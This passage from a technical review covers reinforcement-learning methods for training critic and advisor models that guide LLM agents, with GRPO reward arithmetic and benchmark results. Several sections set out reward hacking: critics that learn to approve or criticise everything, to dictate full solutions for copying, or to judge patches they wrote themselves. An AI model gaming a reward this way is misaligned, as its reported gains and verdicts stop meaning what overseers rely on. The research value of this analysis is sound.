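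Copying also spreads the critic's mistakes. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, Opus suggested modifying some existing classes or possibly adding a new one. The agent wrote 46 lines around the new class and failed, because the correct fix had no such class.

Counting matching lines can overstate how much the agent copied, since the agent might have written the same line itself, especially when the fix is short. General advice contains hardly any code to match, so it would score near zero however closely the agent followed it. The comparison shows that the critic often wrote much of the patch, but not how many of those tasks the agent would have solved without the critic.

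Some of the code that Opus supplied may also have come from memory. OpenAI didn't test Opus 4.6, but it found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the fix for one SWE-bench Verified task, along with a comment from the code. Some of the benchmark's tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, so a critic that remembers the project can supply a name the agent couldn't have worked out. Detailed advice may therefore help less on private code that the critic has never seen.

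*Steer, Don't Solve* reports the opposite result for small critics. With an 8B critic trained on general advice, Qwen3-32B resolved 13.8% of the issues and Qwen3-Next-80B resolved 25.2%. With one trained on detailed advice, they resolved 12.6% and 24.6%. The differences are only six and three issues out of 500. The general critic may also have had more training data, since the trajectories from one of the two training agents yielded 4,532 general examples but only 3,135 detailed ones.

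The evidence that general advice is better for small critics is therefore weak. General advice is still a sensible default, because an 8B critic usually writes worse code than the agent it advises. The trained critics' advice wasn't always very general. In one case, the critic broke its own rules by naming a file and line number as the source of the problem. In another, the critic repeatedly gave much the same advice, and the agent stopped acting on it.

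Specific feedback can help a lot when the details are reliable. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models play 50 text-based games in which a program rejected invalid moves. Feedback that gave the location of the error, the faulty value and the permitted alternatives raised the success rates by 42 and 44 points over the raw error messages. Without the alternatives, the success rates barely changed. The program had access to the permitted alternatives, whereas a critic model has to guess them.

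Wrong details can do more harm than vague advice. Liu and colleagues tested SAGE, a method in which an advisor reads a finished attempt and writes a new plan for a second one, often with line numbers and code. These details were often wrong, and weaker agents followed them anyway. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 21.8% to 18.8%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 13.2% to 18.2%. In one case, the plan named a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it and ended without a patch.

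A small critic may be able to learn to write fixes if it has enough examples. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with four to nine billion parameters on about 1.2 million examples. In each example, GPT-5 scored an answer to a reasoning question, explained the score, suggested a change and rewrote the answer. They kept an example only if two other models gave the same score. The trained critic's rewrites scored higher than the original answers in 73% of cases and lower in 7%. GPT-5 produced the training critiques and also judged the rewrites, so some of this improvement may reflect its own preferences.

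### Whether copying counts as feedback

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) treats critic feedback and help from a stronger model as different mechanisms. In the paper's experiments, a critic can suggest a corrected next action, but the agent decides whether to take it. When a stronger model helps, the agent executes that model's action exactly as given. By this definition, the detailed critiques from Opus were still feedback because the agent could ignore them, though the distinction means little if the agent copies nearly everything it receives.

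It also matters whether the agent copies a command that helps it find information or a patch that gives it the answer. In one example from *Opera*, an agent searched a code repository eight times with an option that its search tool didn't support, and it had hidden the error messages. The critic supplied a working search command, which the agent ran word for word. This led the agent to the right file, but it still had to write the fix.

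A critic can also help when it is no stronger than the agent. When Mei and colleagues used the same model as both agent and critic, the share of DeepSWE tasks solved rose by 6.2 percentage points for each of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These gains can't come from a stronger model's answers, although some may come from the extra computation.

If an agent copies its patch from a critique, a user who only wants a working patch has little reason to care, as long as the tests are good and the critic's model couldn't do the whole task alone for less money. Copying matters more to someone choosing a critic, because a critic that succeeds by supplying solutions may be useless to an agent that is already the better programmer. It also matters if the same critic later approves the patch, because the critic is then partly judging its own work. If a developer trains a critic on whether the agent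 succeeds, the critic can earn the reward by supplying solutions, without giving better advice. Running the critic's model alone on the same tasks, and measuring how much of each patch first appeared in a critique, would show how much of the gain could come from copying.

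## Rewarding a critic when the revised answer is better

A developer can train a critic by having the generator revise its answer using each critique, then rewarding the critic according to how good the revised answer is. This ties the reward to whether the critique helped, which training a critic to imitate a stronger model does not do. Nobody has to grade the critiques themselves, but the developer needs a way to score answers, such as an answer key or, for code, a set of tests.

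When a critic reviews finished answers, the generator first answers a question, and the critic writes several critiques of that answer. The generator, whose weights stay frozen, then writes a separate revision for each critique. A program scores the revisions using tests or an answer key, and training makes the critic more likely to write the critiques that led to higher scores. The critic doesn't see the tests or the answer key, so after training it can review answers to questions that have neither.

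### Turning revisions into rewards

Take the faulty function `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of it:

- Repeated values break the function, so the code should remove duplicates first.
- The function crashes on very short lists, so it needs a length check.
- The code would be clearer if it sorted from largest to smallest.
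- The function is correct.

Only the first critique leads to a revision that passes the tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO, the algorithm introduced earlier, converts each reward into a group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The first critique therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the first critique and lowers that of the other three. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead.)

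Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. One success among eight critiques gets an advantage of +2.65, while four successes among eight get +1 each. Every word in a critique gets the same advantage, so if the first critique had also contained a false remark about speed, training would have reinforced that too.

### RL4F: similarity to a reference answer

In *RL4F* (2023), Akyürek and colleagues used this kind of reward to train a 770-million-parameter critic for a frozen GPT-3. They first fine-tuned the critic on example critiques, then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. The tasks were planning everyday chores, summarising stories and sorting words alphabetically. For plans and summaries, the reward measured how many words and phrases the revision shared with a reference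 text, which is crude because a good plan can use different words. For sorting, the reward depended on how many edits separated the revised list from the correct one.

GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly on its first attempt. Feedback from the fine-tuned critic lowered this to 38.9%. The critic had learned from errors introduced by a program, which weren't necessarily the errors GPT-3 makes. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 66.1%, but the fixed message "Improve the answer." achieved 65.9%, so reinforcement learning had mostly reversed the drop caused by the fine-tuned critic. Correct critiques raised GPT-3's accuracy to 75.9%, which shows that it could benefit from better feedback.

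The trained critic did better on planning, although the task had only 253 training examples. Word overlap with the reference plans was 22.1%, compared with 19.4% for the fine-tuned critic and 15.8% for the fixed message. With critiques written by people, it was 40.7%.

The critic was rewarded when GPT-3's revision improved, even if the critique was false or unreadable. A critic trained this way could drift towards strings of words that happen to improve one generator's revisions. Akyürek and colleagues saw little sign of this, but they had no safeguard against it.

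### CTRL: passing the tests

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to competitive programming. Their method, CTRL, uses the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder as both the frozen generator and the critic's starting point. They trained the critic on 18,820 problems with tests, after removing malformed and duplicate problems from a collection of 26,443.

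The first stage trains the critic without a stronger teacher model. A program runs the generator's draft and turns the result into a hint. If the draft passes some tests and fails others, the hint contains a failing input with the expected and actual output. The critic uses this hint to write a critique, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it to write the same critique without the hint.

In the second stage, the critic writes eight critiques of each draft, and the generator revises the draft once using each critique. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues tried PPO first, but the network that predicts rewards gave unstable estimates. They suspect that it couldn't identify which parts of a critique had earned the reward. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing whole critiques.

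The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. Each figure is a percentage of all the problems, so the first column equals the initial 7.88 plus the fixed programs minus the broken ones.

| Feedback | Correct after revision | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
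| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critic after fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

The fully trained critic, which didn't see any test results, helped as much as an untrained critic that saw them. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24% of the programs were correct. The test set has only 165 problems, so the gain from one round is about six problems, averaged over five runs.

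Reinforcement learning gained 3.4 points over fine-tuning, 2.2 from breaking fewer correct programs and 1.2 from fixing more faulty ones. The disruption rate fell from 38% to 11%, while the recovery rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.1%. Reinforcement learning hardly improved the critic's verdicts. Their F1, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2% to 68.6% with fine-tuning and then to 69.1% with reinforcement learning.

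The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator it had not trained with, but not on every benchmark. GPT-4o's score on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 23.0% with one critique from the trained critic, and to 21.0% with one from GPT-4o itself. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, GPT-4o scored 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained one.

Training may also have taught the critic to recommend slow programs. When the original generator revised its LiveCodeBench programs with the trained critic's help, 16.6% of the revisions timed out, compared with 10.5% of the first drafts. One sample critique recommended replacing a single pass through a string with nested loops over every possible substring.

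### Why better revisions don't teach a critic to judge

A critic has to tell right answers from wrong ones and help repair the wrong ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, call these abilities discriminability and helpfulness. They found that rewarding a critic only for the revised answer improved its helpfulness but left it poor at judging whether answers were right.

One study compared three rewards for training a critic based on Qwen2.5-3B on school arithmetic problems. The first was 1 if the revised answer was right. The second was the change in correctness, so it was −1 when a right answer became wrong. The third was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong.

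With the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative, spoiling fewer right answers but doing little to correct wrong ones. With the third, it became too aggressive, correcting more wrong answers but putting more right ones at risk. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 66 of 100 answers are right, and criticising them would fix 20% of the wrong ones and spoil 12% of the right ones. The table gives the total reward for three kinds of critic.

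| Critic's behaviour | 1 for a right revision | 1 for a correction, 0.2 for keeping a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 66.0 | 13.2 |
| Criticises everything | 64.9 | 18.4 |
| Criticises only wrong answers | 72.8 | 20.0 |

A critic that judges correctly earns the most under both rewards, but judging correctly is hard to learn. It is easier to learn to approve everything or to criticise everything. Approving everything earns more than criticising everything under the first reward and less under the second. Changing the size of the rewards can switch the critic from one habit to the other without teaching it to judge correctly.

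The reward also often doesn't depend on whether the critic's verdict is right. If the critic objects to a right answer and the generator ignores the objection, as Gemini usually did in Tanveer's experiment, the revision is still right and the critic earns the full reward. If the answer is wrong and the generator can't fix it, the critic earns nothing whether it approved the answer or found the exact mistake.

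The training algorithm limits what adjusting these rewards can achieve. When all the critiques in a group concern the same draft, the first two rewards differ by a constant, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the third reward's values of 0.2 and 0 have the same effect as 1 and 0. All three rewards would therefore produce the same advantages under GRPO. Critique-RL uses a related algorithm, RLOO, which compares critiques of the same draft but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

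### Training the verdict first

Xi and colleagues' solution is to train the two abilities in order. In stage one, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The generator doesn't need to revise anything. In stage two, the critic also earns a reward for the revision:

reward = revision is right (1 or 0) + weight × verdict is right (1 or 0)

A penalty keeps the critic close to its stage-one version, so that it doesn't lose its ability to judge answers. *Critique-RL* gives the penalty's weight as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so anyone reproducing the method should test it.

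The researchers trained the critic on three mathematics datasets, with 500 steps in each stage. With Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and critic, Critique-RL raised accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 45.7% to 58.4% after one critique and revision. A critic trained with their version of CTRL reached 53.9%. The critic's verdicts were correct 85.2% of the time with Critique-RL and 71.4% with CTRL. On school arithmetic, Critique-RL raised accuracy from 75.7% to 87.7%, compared with 81.4% for CTRL. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, Critique-RL beat CTRL by only two questions out of 254.

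Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of these gains. A critic trained only with supervised fine-tuning already raised accuracy on MATH to 51.8%. The generator was also trained to revise on 12,000 examples, and the comparisons don't show how well it would have revised without a critique.

The researchers then removed or changed parts of the method, using the 3B models:

| Training | MATH: accuracy | MATH: verdicts | AQuA: accuracy | AQuA: verdicts |
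|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Without stage one | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Without stage two | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Stage two without the verdict reward and penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |

Both stages helped, and the critic's judgement got worse when stage two didn't reward good judgement. But the differences in accuracy are small, at most eight questions each on AQuA. Removing a stage also removes its 500 training steps, so some of the drop may be due to less training.

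Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, controlled better for the amount of training. They first trained a mathematics critic on verdicts alone, then continued from that point with or without a reward for revisions. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was 21.2% with the revision reward and 19.6% without it. On olympiad problems, it was 55.7% with the reward and 53.6% without it. The revision reward therefore added about two points more than further verdict training alone.

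### A good judge may still be a poor helper

Tang and colleagues also found the opposite problem, a critic that judged answers well but barely improved them. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 critiques raised its accuracy at judging AIME answers from 51.8% to 80.6%, but revision with its critiques raised the accuracy of the answers only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Some critiques reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and others found the error but gave only vague advice.

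Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised accuracy after revision to 18.5%, so learning to judge can also make critiques more useful. It also took less compute, because the generator didn't have to write revisions. Critiques grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during training, which may have let the critic check the solution more thoroughly.

The benefit of better verdicts also depends on the generator. When Xi and colleagues paired their critic with a stronger reasoning model on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, their critic's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for the CTRL critic. Accuracy after revision was only 1.4 points higher with their critic, at 30.4% compared with 29.0%.

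A reward for verdicts creates a shortcut of its own if most answers are right or most are wrong, because the critic can score well by always giving the common verdict. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, avoid this when they train a model to write and review web pages. The critic checks each requirement separately, and its verdict reward is:

reward = share of failures identified + share of successes identified − 1

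A critic that approves everything identifies all of the successes but none of the failures, so it gets zero, as does one that rejects everything.

Meng and colleagues tested several rewards for the critic. On WebGen-Bench, a test of building working websites, accuracy after revision was 33.2% with a reward for verdicts, 34.6% with a reward for improving the page, and 33.2% with both from the start. It reached 38.9% when training began with the verdict reward alone and added the improvement reward after 15 updates. This staged version also did best on a second benchmark, scoring 41.5 while the other three scored between 38.0 and 40.5. The same model also learned to write and revise the pages, so the critic's reward could affect the scores by changing those skills too.

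In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe another shortcut. A critic trained to score single responses learned to reproduce the distribution of scores in its training data instead of analysing the responses, so they switched to asking which of two responses was better.

### Which critique deserves the credit

A revised answer can be better for reasons unrelated to the critique. The generator might notice the error when it rereads its answer, or get a better result by chance. Suppose a generator fixes 30% of its wrong answers after a useless critique and 50% after a good one. If it revises a wrong answer once with each critique, the good critique gets the higher reward 35% of the time, the useless one gets it 15% of the time, and they tie the other 50%.

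Averaging over several revisions makes the comparison more informative. With eight revisions under each critique, the good critique comes out ahead 72% of the time and the useless one 14%. Tang and colleagues used eight revisions per critique, and Meng and colleagues used three. The computation needed grows quickly, since eight critiques with eight revisions each require 64 revisions of a single draft.

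Subtracting the group's mean reward removes credit for any improvement that every critique would have produced. If the generator always finds a missing length check when it rereads its code, all the critiques in the group earn the same reward, which becomes zero after the subtraction. This corrects the reward used in training, but a developer still can't tell from it how much of the final gain comes from the critique.

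To measure how much a critique helps, revision with a critique has to be compared with revision alone. Meng and colleagues trained one version of their system to revise pages without a critic. It scored 26.7% on WebGen-Bench, compared with 38.9% for the version with a critic. On the second benchmark the scores were 40.0 without a critic and 41.5 with one, so a second attempt explained most of the gain there. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports a similar test with agents on a shopping website and in simulated science experiments, where guided revisions gained substantially more than new attempts with the same budget.

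The reverse error occurs when a sound critique gets no reward because the generator can't carry it out. In one CTRL sample, the critic correctly rejects a program about numbers arranged in a circle and recommends a union-find structure, which tracks which items belong to the same group. A generator that can't write one will fail the tests, and training will make the critic less likely to give this good advice. More revisions won't help if the generator fails every time.

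*ProCrit* (2026), a method for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, gives a neutral reward to feedback that brings no improvement. This only partly protects the critique from being penalized, because under GRPO a neutral reward still produces a negative advantage if another critique in the group earns a higher one. A separate reward for the verdict is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the generator's skill. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes both credit errors and has a judge score the critique and revision together.

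Penalising advice that the generator can't use makes sense if the critic will work with that generator, because the critic should learn to suggest repairs the generator can make. This training may be a disadvantage with a more capable generator, which could have followed the better advice.

Xi and colleagues checked how often their critic's successes came from good critiques rather than luck. They gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it assess 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. It found that 96.2% gave the correct verdict and rated 93.3% as high quality, so luck explains few of these successes. They didn't check critiques that had failed, so the results don't show how many good ones went unrewarded.

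Solution copying is harder to rule out. CTRL's instructions forbid direct solutions, but its reward doesn't penalise them. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* warns that on tasks a model can solve in one step, the critic's best strategy may be to solve the task and give the generator the solution to copy.

If a critic's main skill is solving the task, a developer could train the generator directly instead. Xi and colleagues tried this on MATH with the 7B model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the generator's answers gave 49.8% accuracy, and SCoRe, which trains a generator to correct itself, gave 56.5%. The frozen generator with the Critique-RL critic reached 58.4%. The lead over SCoRe is 1.9 points, so the argument for a separate critic depends partly on being able to use it with other generators. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, the 7B critic raised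 accuracy on a sample of MATH problems from 79.1% to 80.3%.

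## Training an advisor by whether the agent succeeds

CTRL and Critique-RL reward a critic when the generator's revision of a finished answer is good. An advisor gives advice before the generator starts or while it is still working, and a developer can similarly reward it when the task succeeds. But a long task contains many decisions and the reward comes only at the end, so success may have little to do with any particular piece of advice.

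### Advice before, after or during an attempt

Asawa and colleagues trained small open models, mostly from the Qwen family, to advise commercial models. They could use the commercial models only through an API, the interface by which companies sell access to a model without releasing its weights. Their method, Advisor Models, has three designs:

- In the two-step design, the advisor reads the task and writes advice, and the generator then answers with both in its context.
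- In the three-step design, the generator makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the generator revises. This doubles the calls to the generator in daily use. During training, the developer can collect the first attempts once and reuse them.
- In the many-turn design, the advisor writes before an agent's first action and again after every five actions, once it has read what the agent did and what happened.

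As in CTRL, the generator attempts each task with several versions of the advice, and GRPO makes the advisor more likely to produce the versions that score higher. The developer needs only the generator's output, so API access to the generator is enough.

Training an advisor this way still takes many calls to the generator. With 200 training tasks, 20 passes through them and eight versions of the advice per task in each pass, the generator has to run 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 times. Asawa and colleagues estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. They trained the advisors with cheap generators instead, then used them with stronger generators.

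### What the first advisors learned

The researchers used the three-step design to calculate people's taxes from their financial details and the filing instructions. They used the two-step design to translate Kalamang, a language with very few speakers and little written material, and the many-turn design to fix issues in a Python library. The coding reward favoured speed as well as success:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) ÷ 40 if the agent resolves the issue, and 0 if it doesn't

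A fix after 10 steps earns 0.875 and a fix after 30 steps earns 0.625, so a slow success always earns more than a quick failure. The table shows the results with the generators used in training. The translation score measures how closely the text matches a reference translation.

| Task | Generator alone | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax: correct answers (GPT-4.1 mini) | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
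| Coding: issues resolved (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Coding: average steps | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Translation score (GPT-4o mini) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |

The untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on the tax task by almost 13 points, probably because poor comments led the model to change correct first attempts. The untrained advisor also made the coding agent faster, but the agent resolved fewer issues. After training, the advisor preserved most of the speed increase without reducing the number of issues resolved.

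In one coding issue, a property called `statistics` returned unexpected data. Before training, the advisor wrote a four-part plan with a suggested fix, although it hadn't seen the code. After training, it recommended a single command that searches the project for the word "statistics".

The advisors also helped stronger generators they had not trained with. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the tax task rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. Gemini 3 Pro needed 26.3 steps per coding issue instead of 31.7 and resolved about as many issues. GPT-5's translation score rose only from 46.2 to 47.8, perhaps because its training had already covered most of what the advisor had learned. The abstract reports the tax gain as 27.4%, relative to the starting accuracy. It also reports a 24.6% cut in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3 Pro's cut was 17%.

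These test sets were small, with 25 tax problems, 49 coding issues and 50 translations. GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 points equals four to five tax problems, all from the benchmark's easiest level. Every coding issue came from the same library as the training issues, so the advisor may have learned facts about that library that would be useless elsewhere.

Gains were smaller in a larger test by researchers at Google. *AdviSD* tested advisors trained in the style of Advisor Models for two recent generators, with three training runs each. On 320 tasks that require several rounds of tool use, the advisors raised Gemini 3.7 Flash from 57.8% to 61.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 54.9% to 58.9%. Claude reached 60.4% when a second copy of Claude advised it with no extra training. A developer who can afford a strong model as the advisor should therefore try prompting it before training a small advisor.

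### Knowledge the generator doesn't have

Advisors were most effective when training gave them information that the generator lacked. In one experiment, five users each had a preferred length for reviews, between 10 and 1,000 words, which nobody told the models. The reward was:

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + |actual length − preferred length| ÷ preferred length)

At first, the advisor invented users' preferences. For example, it recommended 500 to 600 words for a user who wanted 10. After training, it recommended 8 to 10 words for that user, and the average reward was 0.94 out of 1.

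The test requests came from the same five users as the training requests, so the advisor could succeed by memorising each user's preferences. This is still useful, because developers often want a model to remember them. With 100 users, the trained advisor raised the reward from 0.62 to 0.85, while a prompt that listed every user's preference reached only 0.63. The advisor could select the relevant preference, whereas the generator apparently had trouble using the long list.

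Training an advisor for GPT-4o mini brought no significant improvement on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Asawa and colleagues suggest that there was no knowledge for the advisor to learn that GPT-4o mini didn't already have.

When the generator's weights are available, training it directly works better than training an advisor. On translation, direct reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31.2 to 42.4, while a three-billion-parameter advisor raised it to 39.0, about 70% of the gain from direct training. Both scores were still rising when training stopped.

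### Giving credit to one piece of advice

In the many-turn design, training scores every piece of advice in a run by the same final result. If an agent receives good advice at step 5 and bad advice at step 10, and then fails, training makes both less likely. With enough runs, the good advice should appear more often in successes than in failures, but this can take a long time to show.

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (October 2026), Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues at Nebius AI reduce this problem by comparing different advice at the same moment. Their method, Caddie, works as follows:

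1. The frozen agent starts a task, and the program stops it at a randomly chosen step. For question answering, this is one of the first ten steps.
2. The advisor reads everything so far and writes 16 critiques, each with a short analysis and advice on what to do next.
3. The program makes 16 copies of the situation and adds one critique to each. The agent continues every copy to the end.
4. Each critique earns a reward based on how its copies ended, and training updates only the advisor.

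The reward for critique *i* is the average result of *N* continuations:

Rᵢ = (1 ÷ N) × (result of continuation 1 + … + result of continuation N)

A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The main experiments used one continuation per critique (*N* = 1), so each critique's reward was either 1 or 0. Using five continuations made training less erratic but led to similar final performance.

The program then converts the rewards into group-relative advantages. If all 16 continuations fail or all succeed, the rewards don't distinguish the critiques, so Caddie discards the group and samples a new one. This wastes many runs on hard tasks. If the agent has a 5% chance of success after any of the critiques, all 16 continuations fail 44% of the time.

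All 16 critiques address the same past mistakes, so differences in results can come only from the critiques and from chance. But branching requires the program to restore the task exactly as it was. This is easy for searches over a fixed set of documents, since the program can replay them. For a coding agent, the program may have to restore files and running processes, and an action such as sending an email can't be undone. Advisor Models avoids this requirement because each run starts from the beginning.

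*AdviSD* still uses whole runs but adds feedback on individual decisions. In its example, an agent searches for flights reliably without help but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when it books. After a failed booking, advice to look up the passenger would have helped, but more detailed advice about the search would have changed nothing. A second model reads the finished run and proposes corrections for up to five decisions. Training uses a correction only if the original advice appears to have influenced the agent's response or if the advisor gave no advice. This raised Gemini's score on the tool-use tasks from 61.4% to 67.8% and Claude's from 58.9% to 63.1%. Choosing the same number of corrections at random gave 62.9% and 60.6%, so most of the benefit comes from how the corrections are chosen.

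### How much Caddie helped

Polezhaev and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as both the agent and the starting point for the advisor, so the gains can't come from a larger model's knowledge. MuSiQue questions require connecting two to four facts. The agent searches 20 supplied passages in one version and Wikipedia in the other. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, such as heating an object in a microwave and putting it away. The researchers trained a separate advisor for each setting and let the agent ask for advice up to three times per task. The table shows success rates.

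| Advisor | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56% | 10.38% | 23.79% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.25% | 16.06% | 20.24% |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 29.13% | 19.19% | 30.22% |
| Caddie | 46.88% | 21.13% | 49.72% |

The results average eight attempts at each of 200 MuSiQue questions and 134 ALFWorld games. The gains with supplied passages and on ALFWorld are far larger than the statistical uncertainty. Caddie also beat Kimi K3, a much larger model not trained as an advisor, though its two-point lead with Wikipedia could be chance.

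In these tests, the agent and the advisor each had a context of 8,192 tokens, and a critique could contain at most 512. An agent that kept searching could run out of context before it answered, so some of the benefit may have come from advice that helped it finish within the limit. MuSiQue answers also had to match a reference almost word for word, so an advisor trained on this score could learn what form of answer the benchmark accepts. Agents with much longer contexts and more flexible scoring might gain less from an advisor.

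### Training the agent first

A developer who has the agent's weights could train the agent instead of an advisor. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, direct training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 21.56% to 49.69%, slightly better than the original agent with Caddie. When the agent stopped improving, Polezhaev and colleagues froze it and trained a new advisor with it. The success rate then rose to 63.56%.

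The old advisor, trained with the original agent, raised the trained agent's score only to 51.69%. The agent had probably stopped making many of the mistakes that the old advisor had learned to correct. With Wikipedia, both advisors raised the score by about four or five points, but the new one had trained only on supplied passages. Training an advisor can therefore add to what direct training achieves, though a developer may have to retrain the advisor after a major change to the agent.

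### Moving an advisor to another agent or task

Caddie's advisors helped every larger agent that the researchers tried on MuSiQue, though sometimes by very little:

| Agent | Supplied passages, alone | Supplied passages, Caddie | Wikipedia, alone | Wikipedia, Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 41.63% | 19.94% | 20.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 55.94% | 26.69% | 27.50% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 51.00% | 20.06% | 26.25% |

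Kimi K3's score fell from 38.56% to 30.19% when it advised itself with supplied passages, but rose by more than 12 points with advice from the trained four-billion-parameter model. Being better at the task evidently did not make Kimi K3 a better advisor. Without advice, it also scored below the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that the short context and strict scoring understated its ability.

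With Wikipedia, the gains for the first two agents were under one point, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also tried the MuSiQue advisors on other kinds of tasks, with a longer, 32,768-token context. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on DeepDive, which requires difficult web research, fell from 48.83% to 44.53% with the advisor trained on supplied passages, but was 49.80% with the one trained on Wikipedia. An advisor that has only ever seen 20 passages may give poor advice about when to stop searching the whole web.

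The Wikipedia advisor also raised Qwen3.8-27B from 50.31% to 58.12% on simulated customer service for a shop, and from 74.38% to 78.12% for an airline. There were only 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks, so the airline gain is less than one task on average. An untrained Qwen3-4B advisor reached 53.75% on the shop tasks, so training produced only part of the improvement there.

Asawa and colleagues also tested advisors with models from a different family than the one they were trained with. The coding advisor, trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced GPT-5's average number of steps from 8.1 to 7.1. The translation advisor, trained with GPT-4o mini, raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 40.2 to 45.1. In *AdviSD*, advisors trained only on final results raised average scores on four unfamiliar benchmarks by less than one point, while those that also learned from selected corrections raised them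 by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.6 with Claude.

Advice in plain language can work with a generator the advisor wasn't trained with, so a developer can train the advisor with a cheaper generator. But the advisor learns to correct the faults of the generator it trains with. In *AdviSD*, advisors trained with Gemini and used with Claude, or the reverse, scored below advisors trained with the model they advised.

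### "Search more" and "answer now"

Polezhaev and colleagues examined Caddie's advice on DeepDive to find out how it helped. Most of the advice was either to search again or to answer with the evidence already found. Qwen3-4B tended to stop searching too early and benefited most from advice about what to search for next. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence and benefited most from advice to answer.

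This could explain some of the uneven transfer, since "search more" helps an agent that gives up early but distracts one that already has the answer. But the evidence is only descriptive. The agents decided when to ask, and nobody assigned the type of advice at random, so "answer now" may have come up more often on tasks the agent was about to solve.

In one DeepDive task, the agent had to identify a 2019 paper about network reliability, and it had already found the right title. An untrained advisor recommended checking the affiliation of a textbook's co-author. The agent spent the rest of its budget on this and never submitted a valid title. Caddie recommended submitting the title, and the agent succeeded.

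In one customer-service task, a shopper wanted a new delivery address and a different watch, but changing the watch first would lock the address. Caddie recommended one update that listed the new address and then the watch. The agent made the changes in that order, and both went through. The untrained advisor recommended verifying the address and the watch again. After receiving that advice, the agent changed the watch first and had to transfer the shopper to a human.

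Caddie's advice was often very specific. In the paper search, it repeated the full title as the answer, despite instructions not to answer the question. The agent's searches had already found that title, so Caddie contributed by recognising that the search was over. On a problem that needs no search, an advisor could produce the whole answer itself.

### Why the reward can teach an advisor to dictate answers

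When the question contains all the information needed to answer it, the advisor's best strategy can be to write out the solution for the generator to copy. If the advisor gives only a hint, the generator has to work out the rest and may make a mistake. If the generator always copies a correct solution, it always succeeds, so no other advice can get a higher reward.

Suppose an advisor writes four pieces of advice about a mathematics problem, and the program averages several attempts with each:

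| Advice | Average result | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A complete, correct solution | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| A useful hint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Another useful hint | 0.5 | 0 |
| A complete, wrong solution | 0.0 | −1.41 |

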